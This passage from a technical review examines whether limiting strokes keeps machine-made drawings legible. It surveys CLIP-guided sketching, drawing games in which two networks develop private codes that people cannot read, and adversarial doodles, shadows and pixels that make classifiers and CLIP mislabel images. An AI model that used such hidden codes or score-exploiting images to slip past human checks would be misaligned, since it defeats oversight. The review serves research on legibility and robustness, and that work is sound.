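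They drew faces with 4, 6, 12, 24 and 36 strokes and scored the results with CLIP. Similarity to the photograph and to the label rose at first and levelled off after 12 strokes, while the sketches kept getting more complex. This suggests that about 12 strokes capture most of what CLIP can detect in a face, though CLIP had also guided the drawing. People might stop benefiting from extra strokes earlier or later than CLIP's scores level off.

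As a third measure, Zhang and colleagues scored each sketch against descriptions of facial movements, such as "inner brow raiser". The similarity started very low and fell as they added strokes, even though a four-stroke face can hardly show a raised inner eyebrow. They suspect that CLIP never learned these terms well, and suggest adding them to the loss to improve the match. That could be risky, because sketches with less facial detail score higher on this measure, and a search that maximized it might produce the kind of sparse, meaningless sketch that a stroke budget is supposed to prevent.

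In the tests with people, CLIPasso and *SketchXplain* sketches all had 24 strokes, so the tests compare the two methods rather than different stroke counts. In the main experiment, 176 people saw a face for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, as a photograph, a sketch or another kind of image, and chose one of six expressions. They agreed with the classifier's label significantly more often when they saw a *SketchXplain* sketch than a CLIPasso one. They were also better at identifying the facial movements behind the expression.

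The stroke budget can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both programs. Either the starting positions or the extra terms in the loss made the sketches easier to read, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In interviews with 19 other people, one complained that CLIPasso's lines were incomplete and didn't align with the facial features. Another thought a CLIPasso sketch matched the face well but had "too many lines" to tell whether the person was surprised.

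## Line drawings two networks make for each other

In a drawing game, one neural network draws a photograph in a few lines, and another uses only the drawing to pick the photograph from a set. Training rewards the networks for correct picks, whatever the drawing looks like, so only the stroke budget could push the drawings towards likeness. With 20 lines, the networks almost always succeeded, but people using the same drawings did no better than guessing.

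### Twenty lines and a hundred photographs

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, compared six versions of this game, which they had introduced earlier that year. The sender network outputs 80 numbers, the endpoint coordinates of 20 straight black lines, which a differentiable renderer turns into a drawing. The receiver network scores how well each candidate photograph matches the drawing. In training, the candidates were the correct photograph and 99 distractors, all from a dataset with ten categories such as cats and ships. The sender never receives the distractors, so its drawing has to distinguish the correct photograph from almost any others.

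Training uses a hinge loss. Write s_right for the score of the right photograph and s_k for the score of distractor k. In its standard form, the loss is

loss = Σ max(0, 1 − s_right + s_k)

which falls to zero once the right photograph outscores every distractor by at least 1. Gradients flow from the receiver back through the drawing to the sender, so the two networks adapt to each other.

In the first experiments with the game, the receiver picked the right photograph out of 100 in 71.8 per cent of games, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing. The drawings looked like random sets of lines. Adding a perceptual loss made them much easier to recognize. This loss, like CLIPasso's, compares the drawing and the photograph at several layers of a pre-trained vision network. The receiver's success rate barely changed, at 69.6 per cent.

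The follow-up also tried adding CLIPDraw's loss, comparing four warped and cropped copies of each drawing with the photograph's vector instead of a phrase's. Mihai and Hare ran each version with CLIP's image network and with VGG16, an older classifier trained on ImageNet. Six people then took the receiver's place in a pilot study, playing 30 games per version with 10 photographs to choose from.

| Vision network | Training signal | Networks: right photograph | People: right photograph | People: right category |
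|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Game only | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| VGG16 | Game and perceptual loss | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| VGG16 | Game and warped copies | 86.7% | 34% | 49.3% |
| CLIP | Game only | 93.3% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| CLIP | Game and perceptual loss | 96.7% | 45.3% | 63.3% |
| CLIP | Game and warped copies | 96.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |

Someone guessing would pick the right photograph 10 per cent of the time. They would get the category right about 19 per cent of the time, because roughly one distractor in ten is in the target's category. The game-only drawings therefore gave people no useful information, even about the category. The study was small, and the networks' figures appear to rest on 30 games each, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the rise from 5.6 to 62.7 per cent is far too large to be chance.

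This directly tests the strong claim that a stroke budget forces drawings to be legible. The budget was 20 lines throughout and the reward was the machine's success, yet drawings ranged from illegible to fairly legible depending on the added loss. Legible drawings were possible within the budget and earned almost the same reward as illegible ones (L(20) and I(20) were about equal, in the earlier notation), so the game did not steer the search toward legible drawings.

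The first experiments also varied the line budget, always with the perceptual loss. When the budget rose from 20 lines to 50, people picked the correct photograph about as often (38.3 and 37.2 per cent) but got the category right less often (55.6 and 47.8 per cent). In a version where the receiver had to find a different photograph of the same kind of object, people's success rose from 23.9 to 38.9 per cent with the extra lines. With six participants, these results don't favour either budget.

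### How lines can carry a private code

Mihai and Hare compare the game-only drawings to hash codes, short strings that a computer calculates from files to identify them. The same file always gives the same string, and different files almost always give different ones, but a reader can learn nothing about a file's contents from its string.

A sender could use lines to encode properties of a photograph. For example, the height of one line could stand for how green the photograph is, and its slope for how bright the top half is. The receiver would then look for a photograph with those properties. Training can establish this convention because it adjusts both networks at once, but a person who sees the line cannot tell what its slope stands for.

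Limiting the number of strokes doesn't prevent the two networks from using a code, because a budget large enough for a recognizable drawing is almost certainly large enough for a code too. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 100 photographs apart, and a recognizable drawing of a dog takes far more information than that. Even if the receiver could distinguish only ten positions along each side of the canvas, 20 lines would allow 10^80 combinations of coordinates.

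A legible drawing can also carry a code. A viewer who always recognized the category but nothing else would pick the right photograph about 65 per cent of the time, since some distractors share the category. The networks picked correctly 96.7 per cent of the time with the most legible drawings, so these must have contained further information. Mihai and Hare leave open whether that information was something people can see, such as the animal's pose, or a code.

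Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, measured how private these codes are by pairing senders with receivers from separate training runs. Each drawing again had 20 straight lines, and the receiver chose from ten images. Networks trained alone, as both sender and receiver, chose correctly 95 per cent of the time on handwritten digits with their own drawings, but only 22.9 per cent with drawings by networks from other runs. On small colour photographs, success fell from 60 to 15.7 per cent.

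Training the networks in larger groups, where each one drew for all the others, made the drawings much easier for strangers to use. Success with strangers rose to 89.8 per cent for digits in groups of 256 and to 46.0 per cent for photographs in groups of 64. The drawings also became more like sketches that Kim had optimized purely for likeness. The trend held with budgets of 10 and 30 lines, so the improvement came from the variety of partners.

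However, Kim describes even the largest groups' sketches as "highly abstract to the human eye" and did not test them on people. As with White's ensemble of classifiers, agreement among many networks can remove the quirks of one pair without making the drawings recognizable to people.

### Viewers that cannot learn a code

CLIP can't learn a code from a drawing program, because its weights stay fixed while the program draws. The program has to use features that CLIP already associates with the text. Fernando and colleagues, in their 2020 essay on drawing games, argue that this kind of pressure separates drawings from words. A listener has to learn a language, but an artist works for viewers whose vision is already trained and who will make little effort to learn the artist's private conventions.

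Their example is a triangle. An artist could draw its outline, list the coordinates of its corners or store its image as a compressed file. All three methods are systematic, and someone who knew the rule could recover any triangle from any of them. A viewer who hadn't learned a rule would recognize the triangle only from the outline. Mihai and Hare's codes were also systematic in this sense, since they worked for photographs outside the training data.

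Fernando and colleagues tested the idea on a simple scene, a yellow circle whose position the drawing had to convey. When the viewer learned alongside the drawer, the drawings didn't resemble the scene. They began to resemble it only when the reward came from a network that had already learned to reproduce such scenes and had never trained on drawings. The evidence is a few pictures of one circle, but it agrees with the larger experiments.

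The CLIP versions of Mihai and Hare's game show why it matters which parts of the viewer can learn. CLIP's own weights were also frozen in these versions, but the sender and receiver each had a few trainable layers on top, which were enough to develop a code. Mihai and Hare used plain CLIP to compare the drawings with texts such as "a drawing of a cat". It matched the game-only drawings to the right category 9.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Maximizing the ordinary CLIP score would not favor those scribbles.

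A fixed scorer rules out codes that both sides must learn, but the drawing program can still adapt to the scorer's existing weaknesses, such as CLIP's response to written words. A pre-trained viewer makes drawings legible to people only as far as its vision resembles theirs. When Fernando and colleagues used a fixed ImageNet classifier as the viewer, their program ignored the photograph it was given and learned a single picture for the whole category.

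Mihai and Hare's results also suggest that CLIP overrates drawings it helped to make, as they caution themselves. CLIP chose the right category for 96.4 per cent of the drawings made with its own perceptual loss and 96.6 per cent of those made with warped copies. People were right for 63.3 and 83.3 per cent, so CLIP's accuracy did not reflect a large difference in legibility. CLIP did worse than people on the VGG16 drawings made with a perceptual loss, which it had not guided, choosing correctly for 24.0 per cent while people did so for 55.6 per cent. The two tasks differed slightly, because people chose among photographs and CLIP among texts.

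They also say that matching the final vectors without warping and cropping does not make the drawings resemble the photographs. This is close to the test missing from the CLIPDraw experiments, which would have combined a small stroke budget with no augmentation. They give no figures, and their target was a photograph instead of a phrase, but the remark suggests that limiting a drawing to 20 lines can't replace augmentation.

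### When a tight budget favours the code

A smaller budget can make illegible drawings more rewarding. In *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the sender turns a photograph into a black-and-white sketch, and the receiver uses the sketch to answer a question about the photograph. The sender has no access to the question. The budget limits the share of pixels the sketch may fill.

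Lei and colleagues trained one model only for correct answers, one only for likeness as measured by CLIP, and one for both. Twelve people rated 3,000 sets of the sketches from 0, fully understandable, to 1, impossible to understand. The average was 0.998 for the answers-only model, 0.600 for the mixed model and 0.478 for the likeness-only model. Training for likeness made the sketches easier to understand, but even the likeness-only model's average was near the middle of the scale.

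When the sketches could fill less than 30 per cent of the pixels, the answers-only model gave the most accurate answers. With more pixels, the likeness model was equally accurate. Tightening the budget therefore reduced accuracy most for the more legible sketches, which is the opposite of what a regularizer should do. The result may not apply to stroke budgets, because a pixel budget allows scattered dots and because the answers-only model's receiver was also learning, which let the model develop a code.

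Another way to limit strokes is to penalize their use. In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2021), the sender draws five strokes at a time, and the receiver either picks a photograph or waits for more. The reward for a correct pick shrinks with each wait. The sender had first trained on human sketches, so it could already trace the main edges of an object. Under pressure to finish early, the two networks moved from likeness towards simpler conventional signs. They returned to more lifelike drawings for subjects outside their shared conventions.

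People also leave out detail when their partner can identify the drawing without it. In *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication*, Fan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) had 192 people play a drawing game in pairs, with four objects on screen. When the four were of different kinds, such as a bird, a car, a chair and a dog, the person drawing used about 8 strokes and the partner identified the right object 99.7 per cent of the time. When all four were of the same kind, the drawings took about 13.5 strokes. Outsiders, who didn't know the four options, then tried to match each sketch to one of all 32 objects in the study. They succeeded with 37.5 per cent of the sparser sketches and 54.2 per cent of the more detailed ones.

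Repeated play can produce something closer to a private code. Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023), in *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, asked pairs of people to draw the same objects eight times each. The drawings used fewer strokes each round, while the partner's accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent. Different pairs' drawings of the same object grew less alike, but they kept the visual features that distinguished the object from the others on screen. People can recognise a likeness the first time they see it, so each pair could start with one and gradually simplify it. Mihai and Hare's networks had to learn what the lines meant from scratch, and without an added loss, nothing in their training pushed them to start from a likeness.

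## Photographs misclassified after a few curves or shapes are added

A fixed classifier can't learn a code as Mihai and Hare's networks did, but a few lines can still make it misclassify an image. Researchers have tested this by adding curves or shapes to photographs that a network had labelled correctly. Several varied only the number of shapes, which few studies of drawing programs do, so their results give some idea of how quickly exploitation becomes harder as the budget shrinks.

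### One black curve or three

Nara and Matsui used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories such as crabs, wrenches and helicopters. They trained two classifiers on it, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/32 has the same design as the image network in one version of CLIP but was trained differently. For each classifier, they took 400 photographs that it labelled correctly and used a program to search for thin black curves that would change the label to any wrong one. Twenty people then copied the successful curves by hand.

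| Classifier | Curves | Numbers to adjust | Labels changed, out of 400 | Hand copies that also worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 8 | 64 (16%) | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 24 | 247 (62%) | 208 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 8 | 53 (13%) | 35 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 24 | 171 (43%) | 131 |

Using one curve instead of three cut the number of changed labels by about 70 per cent. The program was searching for failures, so the smaller budget made them harder for an optimizer to find, not just rarer among random scribbles. One curve still changed the label of about one photograph in seven. The true share is probably higher, because the program tried at most three starting positions per photograph and kept only doodles that still worked after small random warps.

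Those warps are a form of augmentation. When Nara and Matsui left out the warps, far fewer of the hand copies worked. Augmentation made the drawings in CLIPDraw recognizable, but here it made misleading marks more robust, because it favours marks that survive distortion whether or not they depict anything.

### Showing the doodles to a second classifier

Nara and Matsui also tested each classifier on the hand-drawn doodles that had fooled the other. Doodles made for the ResNet-50 fooled the ViT-B/32 in 27 per cent of cases with one curve and 24 per cent with three. Doodles made for the ViT-B/32 fooled the ResNet-50 in 17 per cent of cases with one curve and 20 per cent with three. Without the warps, no rate was above 14 per cent.

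A held-out scorer would therefore have caught roughly three quarters or more of these doodles, even though both classifiers had learned from the same photographs. The proportion it missed hardly changed with the number of curves, but the total rose. Applying the transfer scores to the hand copies in the table suggests that both classifiers would misclassify about 14 of the 400 photographs with one curve and about 50 with three. A held-out check and a small budget can therefore each remove failures that the other leaves in.

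Some of the doodles that passed may not be good evidence of shared weaknesses. A line through the middle of an object could confuse any classifier, and the study did not compare its doodles with random ones of the same size.

### Helicopters, leopards and a hidden crab

On one photograph of a helicopter, the curves formed three small circles, and the ResNet-50 labelled it an airplane. Nara and Matsui drew three small circles on other photographs of helicopters and got the same result. One curve on a leopard's body led to the label "mayfly", and one line on a wrench led to "umbrella". Nara and Matsui show a few photographs for each pattern and don't report how often it causes the wrong label.

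These marks are simple enough for a person to describe and copy, but they don't necessarily look like what the new label names. The circles might pass for windows or engines, but it is much harder to see a mayfly in a curve drawn on a leopard.

Other doodles worked by covering part of the photograph. The ResNet-50 had recognized a crab mainly from its lower left part. When the curves hid that part, the network relied on a leg that looked like an ant's and classified the photograph as an ant. Nara and Matsui admit that some doodles destroy the meaning of the picture, and they didn't ask people to label the altered photographs. In such cases, a person might make the same mistake as the classifier. A program drawing on a blank canvas has no existing image to cover, so we can learn little about it from these successes.

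### Triangles and circles as a faint overlay

In *Art-Attack*, Williams and Li (2022) set a harder target by requiring the classifier to give one particular wrong label. This is closer to the task of a drawing program that aims at one text. They evolved transparent shapes, much as Tian and Ha did for their abstract pictures, but laid them over photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. The overlay could change each colour value by at most 5 per cent of its range, so a person should still see the original subject, though Williams and Li didn't test this. They attacked three classifiers, using 100 photographs for each and trying all nine wrong labels for every photograph.

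| Added to the photograph | Numbers to adjust | Reached the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73.0–80.9% |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90.0–95.8% |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 74.6–82.7% |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89.4–95.8% |
| 5 circles | 35 | 54.4–58.6% |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94.3–99.0% |
| 1 altered pixel | 5 | 4.1–9.6% |
| 5 altered pixels | 25 | 13.3–26.7% |

The ranges cover the three classifiers. For comparison, Williams and Li also ran an older method that can change a pixel by any amount, and the pixel rows show its results.

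Cutting the triangles from 35 to 5 removed six sevenths of the adjustable numbers but lowered the success rate by only 15 to 18 percentage points. Cutting the circles from 100 to 5 lowered it by about 40 points. Smaller budgets therefore make fooling rarer, but five faint shapes still work more than half the time. Of the settings in the table, only a single altered pixel kept the rate below 10 per cent for every classifier, and one pixel is too few to draw a picture.

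The type of shape mattered as much as the number. Five triangles caused misclassification far more often than five pixels, probably because a triangle can cover most of the image. Size may also explain part of the gap between triangles and circles, since Williams and Li limited each circle to about 8 per cent of the image.

With still more triangles or rectangles, the success rate levelled off and then fell. The program can make surplus shapes transparent, so adding shapes can't make the best possible overlay worse. Williams and Li attributed the fall to the larger search space, since every run had the same 10,000 tries. Tian and Ha suspected a similar cause for their poor picture of Tokyo. If an experimenter compares budgets using a short search, a budget may therefore seem hard to exploit only because the program got stuck.

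### Colour, reach and corners

Coloured curves can cause more misclassifications than black ones. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (Jere, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) reports that one scratch in a single colour produced the attacker's chosen label 66 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) reports that three such scratches changed a ResNet-50's label for 97.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs. In the Caltech-101 study, three black curves changed the label for 62 per cent.

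Colour is only one possible reason for that difference. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, so a small change to an image is more likely to cause a misclassification. Nara and Matsui avoided ImageNet for this reason. Another possible reason is that their doodles still had to cause misclassification after being warped.

*Adversarial Scratches* also compares the curves with square patches of about the same area. The three curves have 27 adjustable numbers, while a patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values. The best patch method nevertheless fooled the network on only 79.5 per cent of photographs, and one that estimated gradients for the patch fooled it on 40.6 per cent. Curves can reach across the picture, and 10,000 tries can explore 27 numbers much more thoroughly than 1,200. A smaller encoding can evidently make it easier to fool the network when the search is short.

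In some experiments, a single shape was enough to change a classifier's label. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, darkened one triangular area of a traffic sign and changed the label in 98 per cent of cases for a classifier of American signs and 90 per cent for one of German signs. Polygons with nine corners raised these rates to 99.6 and 97.6 per cent. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) found a similar pattern for programs that detect pedestrians in infrared images, where adding lines made the attack more successful, but only marginally after the second line.

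Zhong and colleagues lowered the attack's success rate more by retraining the classifier than by simplifying the shape. After they retrained it on photographs with random shadows, the triangle's success rate fell from 98 to 59 per cent for American signs and from 90 to 74 per cent for German ones. Reducing the shape from nine corners to three had lowered the rate by only about 2 and 7 points, respectively.

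### Why a photograph is an easier start

The classifiers in these experiments choose from a fixed list of labels, and every search starts with a photograph that already contains most of the evidence needed for a wrong label. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a helicopter a score of 0.28 for "helicopter" and 0.26 for "airplane". The added strokes only have to shift the difference by a little over 0.02 to change the answer. A program that starts with a blank canvas has to supply all the evidence for an airplane.

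The fooling rates therefore probably overstate how easily the same number of strokes could produce a meaningless drawing with a high score. They don't measure I(k), the best score of an illegible image with k primitives, because the photograph supplies most of what the classifier responds to. However, the shapes in *Art-Attack* were almost invisible, while the strokes in a drawing can be solid black, which should make a high score easier to reach.

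### Dots, lights and lines on CLIP-type models

*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) later tested CLIP itself, altering 4, 9 or 16 pixels in photographs that CLIP ViT-B/32 had classified correctly among the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Changing 4 scattered pixels, less than 0.01% of the image, made the model give a chosen wrong label to 50 of 100 photographs, and changing 16 did so for 68.

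These results come close to a dose-response curve for CLIP, and the curve is as shallow as the one for triangles. The attack also succeeded more often against CLIP than against the study's two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, for which the success rate never exceeded 45 per cent. Botocan and colleagues suspect that training without fixed categories makes CLIP-type models more vulnerable. However, the attack used dots rather than strokes, and the dots didn't have to keep working under the random crops that CLIPDraw uses.

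*When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested four CLIP-type models on 300 photographs of everyday scenes. It compared the shadow method of Zhong and colleagues with a method that relights the whole scene with three simulated lamps, described by 12 numbers. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol but changed only the pixels along two crossed lines, about 1 per cent of the image. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model still labelled correctly.

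| Model | Unaltered | One shadow | Random lamps | Optimized lamps | Crossed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 97 | 84 | 71 | 46 | 30 |
| Meta-CLIP L/14 | 98 | 82 | 81 | 64 | 61 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 84 | 64 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 93 | 79 | 67 | 51 | 41 |

The shadow is the closest example here to a single added primitive. It lowered the models' accuracy by between 3 and 16 points, a much smaller drop than it caused in the traffic-sign classifiers.

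The lamps had a larger effect, but the search accounts for only part of it. Randomly placed lamps caused between a third and three fifths of the loss. The image generator that did the relighting may also have altered more than the light. Two lamps worked better than three. Unlike a transparent triangle, a lamp in this system has a minimum brightness and can't be switched off, so three lamps can't always reproduce the effect of two.

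The crossed lines look like a two-stroke drawing, but each of their 1,532 pixels can have its own colour, which gives 4,596 adjustable numbers, compared with 24 for three black curves. Hu and colleagues found that the position and angle of the lines hardly mattered, while their width and density mattered a lot. The program was evidently using the lines as an area to fill with a pattern. It reached its chosen label 83 per cent of the time with the lines, and 94 per cent when it could place the same number of altered pixels anywhere. Allowing only one colour per stroke would remove most of the remaining freedom.

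Hu and colleagues also had a separate model, BLIP-2, caption 214 of the altered photographs. The CLIP-type model gave 177 of them the chosen wrong label, but none of the 214 captions mentioned that label. Asking a held-out model to describe a picture freely may therefore be a stricter check than asking it to score one text. The conditions favoured captioning, though, because BLIP-2 could still describe the original subject. A meaningless drawing on a blank canvas would have no other subject to describe.

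### Shapes that already mean something

A single shape can influence CLIP without any optimization. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports that a red circle drawn on a photograph directs CLIP to whatever is inside it. A circle around a person also made CLIP more likely to describe them as a criminal or a missing person. The paper links the effect to the training data, which presumably includes news pictures with circled faces. The effect of such markings varies between models. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), red boxes around off-centre objects lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy by 10.1 points but did not change the accuracy of the larger ViT-L/14.

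A circle takes one stroke, so even the tightest budget allows it. For a prompt such as "a missing person", a circle could raise the CLIP score without helping to depict anyone, although these experiments added marks to photographs rather than an empty canvas.

Logos may offer a similar shortcut for more subjects. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) found that unrelated logos and other graphics mislead models of several designs, and that graphics without text are the hardest to defend against. Many logos consist of two or three plain shapes. A scorer trained on images without text might stop a drawing program from writing a company's name, but could still reward the program for drawing the company's logo.

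## Unrecognizable images from compact encodings

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from scratch, without the head start of altering a photograph. They tried changing the pixels directly and changing a small network that computes the pixels. The small network led to much higher scores and to images that people could not recognize. It uses fewer numbers than the pixels do, so its scores should have been lower if using fewer numbers made exploitation harder.

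### Pixels and coordinate networks

In a direct encoding, every part of the image has its own number. Nguyen and colleagues gave each pixel in a 256 by 256 image a hue, a saturation and a brightness, for a total of 196,608 numbers. Each number mutated independently of its neighbours.

In an indirect encoding, one number can affect many parts of the image. Theirs was a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small neural network that takes a position (x, y) and outputs a colour. Running it once for every position fills the canvas. Each unit in the network applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A very small CPPN might compute

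brightness(x, y) = e^(−x²) · sin(20y)

Because x is measured from the centre, the first factor is the same on the left and right, so the image is symmetrical. The second factor repeats from top to bottom, which makes stripes. Changing the 20 to 40 doubles the number of stripes, whereas a search over pixels would have to make thousands of coordinated changes to get the same result.

The networks started with no units between input and output and gained units as they evolved, so the search tried simple patterns before complicated ones. People hope a stroke budget will also push a search toward simple forms.

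### A better search for fooling images

The classifier was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The search kept the highest-scoring image so far for each of the 1,000 categories. At each step it mutated one of these images, and the mutated image replaced the stored one in any category where it scored higher.

The pixel search reached a median confidence of 21.59 per cent across the categories after 20,000 generations, while the CPPN search reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000. AlexNet's median confidence for photographs it labelled correctly was 86.7 per cent, so a typical CPPN image scored about as well as a photograph of the object.

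Any image that a CPPN can make can also be stored as pixel values, so the compact encoding added no new fooling images, and the best possible fooling score with pixels is at least as high as with a CPPN. When Nguyen and colleagues used gradients to change the pixels, they reached 99.99 per cent confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. The CPPN helped the search find fooling images because it easily produces coherent patches of colour, which random mutation of separate pixels rarely does.

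Nguyen and colleagues note that many of the images contain features of their category. The "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" has red seams across a white surface, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. As with White's prints, the score did not reward assembling these features into an object.

Some evidence suggests that people find the images hard to recognize. Zhou and Firestone tested people on 48 patterns from this experiment, and participants rarely picked the classifier's label when choosing among all 48 labels. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a few images, including those labeled bagel and strawberry, do resemble their subjects once the viewer knows the label.

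### People choosing from the same kind of image

The most useful comparison is with Picbreeder, the website where people bred images from CPPNs. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), users saw 15 candidates and selected the appealing ones, and the program mutated those to make the next 15. Users could also continue from an image someone else had published.

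They found faces, cars, butterflies and a skull this way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the vast majority of CPPN images as uninterpretable blobs, yet Picbreeder's users discovered thousands of interesting ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on some of these images, and its top label was often related to the name the user had given the image.

So the encoding allowed pictures that both people and the classifier could recognize, but the classifier's score did not select them. The best illegible score, I, was at the top of the scale for many categories. Once an illegible image has 99.99 per cent confidence, a legible one can beat it by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to guide the search.

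The comparison has a weakness, because Picbreeder's users not only had human vision but also had no fixed target. If a face began to look like a frog, a user could start breeding frogs. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* recounts an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's own algorithm the finished skull and butterfly as explicit targets, and it could not evolve either of them again. A search with a fixed goal can therefore miss a legible image even when the score would reward it, which may also have contributed to the AlexNet results.

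In their 2026 version of Picbreeder with AI models as users, Earle and colleagues included an archive made by choosing images at random. They measured how well each archive covered 1,824 everyday objects by using SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP, to find the best match for each object's name. The human-made archive scored 0.089 and the random one 0.080. The archives made with 1,000 personalities scored 0.088, although 10 to 20 per cent of their images were meaningless patterns. Because the measure uses only the best match for each name, it hardly penalizes such patterns, so a high score is weak evidence that an archive is legible.

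### Removing the repeated parts

Many of the evolved images repeat one element across the canvas. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it contributed to the score or was only a side effect of the encoding. They removed some of the copies by hand and scored the images again. In many cases the confidence fell, so the extra copies had been raising it.

The drop was small, however, because most of the confidence came from the copies that remained. A stroke budget that left room for only one grid of buttons would remove the repetition but keep most of the confidence. This suggests that a budget may not prevent exploitation even if it rules out repetition such as CLIPDraw's many sailboats. AlexNet may respond to repetition differently from CLIP, though.

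Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these classifiers learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of an object. A network that had learned the structure of a fox should give a lower score to an image with many pairs of fox ears.

### Adding classifiers and retraining them

White used several classifiers together to keep out meaningless drawings. Nguyen and colleagues tried the same with three networks, averaging their confidence scores. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2 per cent, and 231 of the 1,000 categories had an image above 90 per cent. The ensemble was harder to fool, but it could still be fooled. Two of the three networks had nearly the same design, so a more varied group might have been harder to fool.

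A held-out classifier caught more of the images when its design differed from that of the network they were evolved for. AlexNet's label matched GoogLeNet's on only 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet's matched AlexNet's on 17.3 per cent of those evolved for AlexNet. For two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the labels matched on 64.4 per cent. A checker therefore needs to differ from the network that guided the search in more than its starting weights.

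They also retrained AlexNet with 9,000 of the evolved images in a new category for fooling images. The median confidence reached by a new search fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images into the new category, because it had learned to detect the look of CPPN images, whether or not they depicted anything. If such a network were used to score a drawing program's output, it might reject good drawings along with bad ones.

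Retraining failed for a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, each with new fooling images, evolution could still produce images that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

### One image for many captions

Freiberger and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP and added a harder requirement, that a single image should match many captions. They call such images CLIPMasterPrints. For captions c₁ to c_n, the search maximizes the lowest of the scores:

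min [ score(x, c₁), …, score(x, c_n) ]

Using the minimum stops the search from matching a few captions very well and neglecting the rest.

A short calculation shows why one image can match so many texts. Suppose that every pair of captions has a cosine similarity of ρ. The direction that serves all n of them equally well is their average, and a vector pointing that way scores

√[ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n ]

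on every caption. For ten captions with nothing in common, ρ is 0 and the score is 0.32. The ten paintings average only 0.29 on their own titles, so a vector that compromises between ten unrelated texts can already beat them. To reach 0.54, the captions need a similarity of only about 0.21, and ten titles in the form "work by artist" are probably more alike than that. Whether a search can reach such a vector depends on which images the encoding allows.

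Freiberger and colleagues tried three restrictions on the image:

| Search | What it could change | Scores on the ten titles | Average lead over the paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, from random pixels | 338,688 pixel values | 0.54–0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gradients, from an existing picture | The same values, by at most 15 levels out of 255 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.17 |
| Evolution | 7,056 numbers for an image decoder | 0.32–0.38 | 0.04 |

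The evolved image beat nine of the paintings, whose scores range from 0.27 to 0.33, and tied with the highest-scoring one, *Las Meninas*. Most of the lead over the paintings disappeared when the number of adjustable values was cut to one forty-eighth, but only a gradient search over the same 7,056 values would show how much of the drop came from the encoding.

In a test with 25 ImageNet labels, the restriction made less difference. The smaller encoding lowered the score a good deal, but the evolved image, now with 3,136 numbers, still scored higher than 97.92 per cent of the real photographs with those labels. The unrestricted pixel image scored higher than 99.92 per cent.

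The evolved image also held up better when Freiberger and colleagues blurred parts of it, which they attribute to its coarser, higher-contrast patterns. Random crops might therefore be less effective against fooling images from a compact encoding than against the fine noise produced by a pixel search.

Neither of these compact encodings is a stroke budget. A CPPN can cover the canvas with stripes using one or two numbers, and the other encoding has 7,056 numbers, about nine times the length of the vector in this version of CLIP. Sixteen curves have 208 numbers and can't tile the canvas with a pattern. The experiments show that compactness in general offers no protection, but they don't settle whether the particular limits of a few curves offer some.

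Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, altered a picture by at most 16 levels per colour value to move its vector toward the average vector of 100 captions. When they added it to a collection of 5,000 photographs and searched with 25,000 captions, the altered picture came first for more than 21,000 of them. The unaltered photograph that came first most often did so for 102.

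### Closing the modality gap

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the problem to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image vectors and text vectors occupy. An ordinary picture's vector stays in the image region, so it can't get close to its caption's vector. They hypothesize that the vector of an image unlike any normal picture can leave that region and come closer to many captions than a true match does.

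Their altered picture fits this explanation. It still looked much like the original to a person, but the similarity between the two image vectors was only 0.29. Limiting the changes to 10 levels gave poor results, so the method worked only with larger changes.

If the gap is the cause, narrowing it should help. They calculated the average image vector ī and the average text vector t̄ for ImageNet, and moved every vector a quarter of the way along the difference:

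image′ = image + 0.25(t̄ − ī)

text′ = text − 0.25(t̄ − ī)

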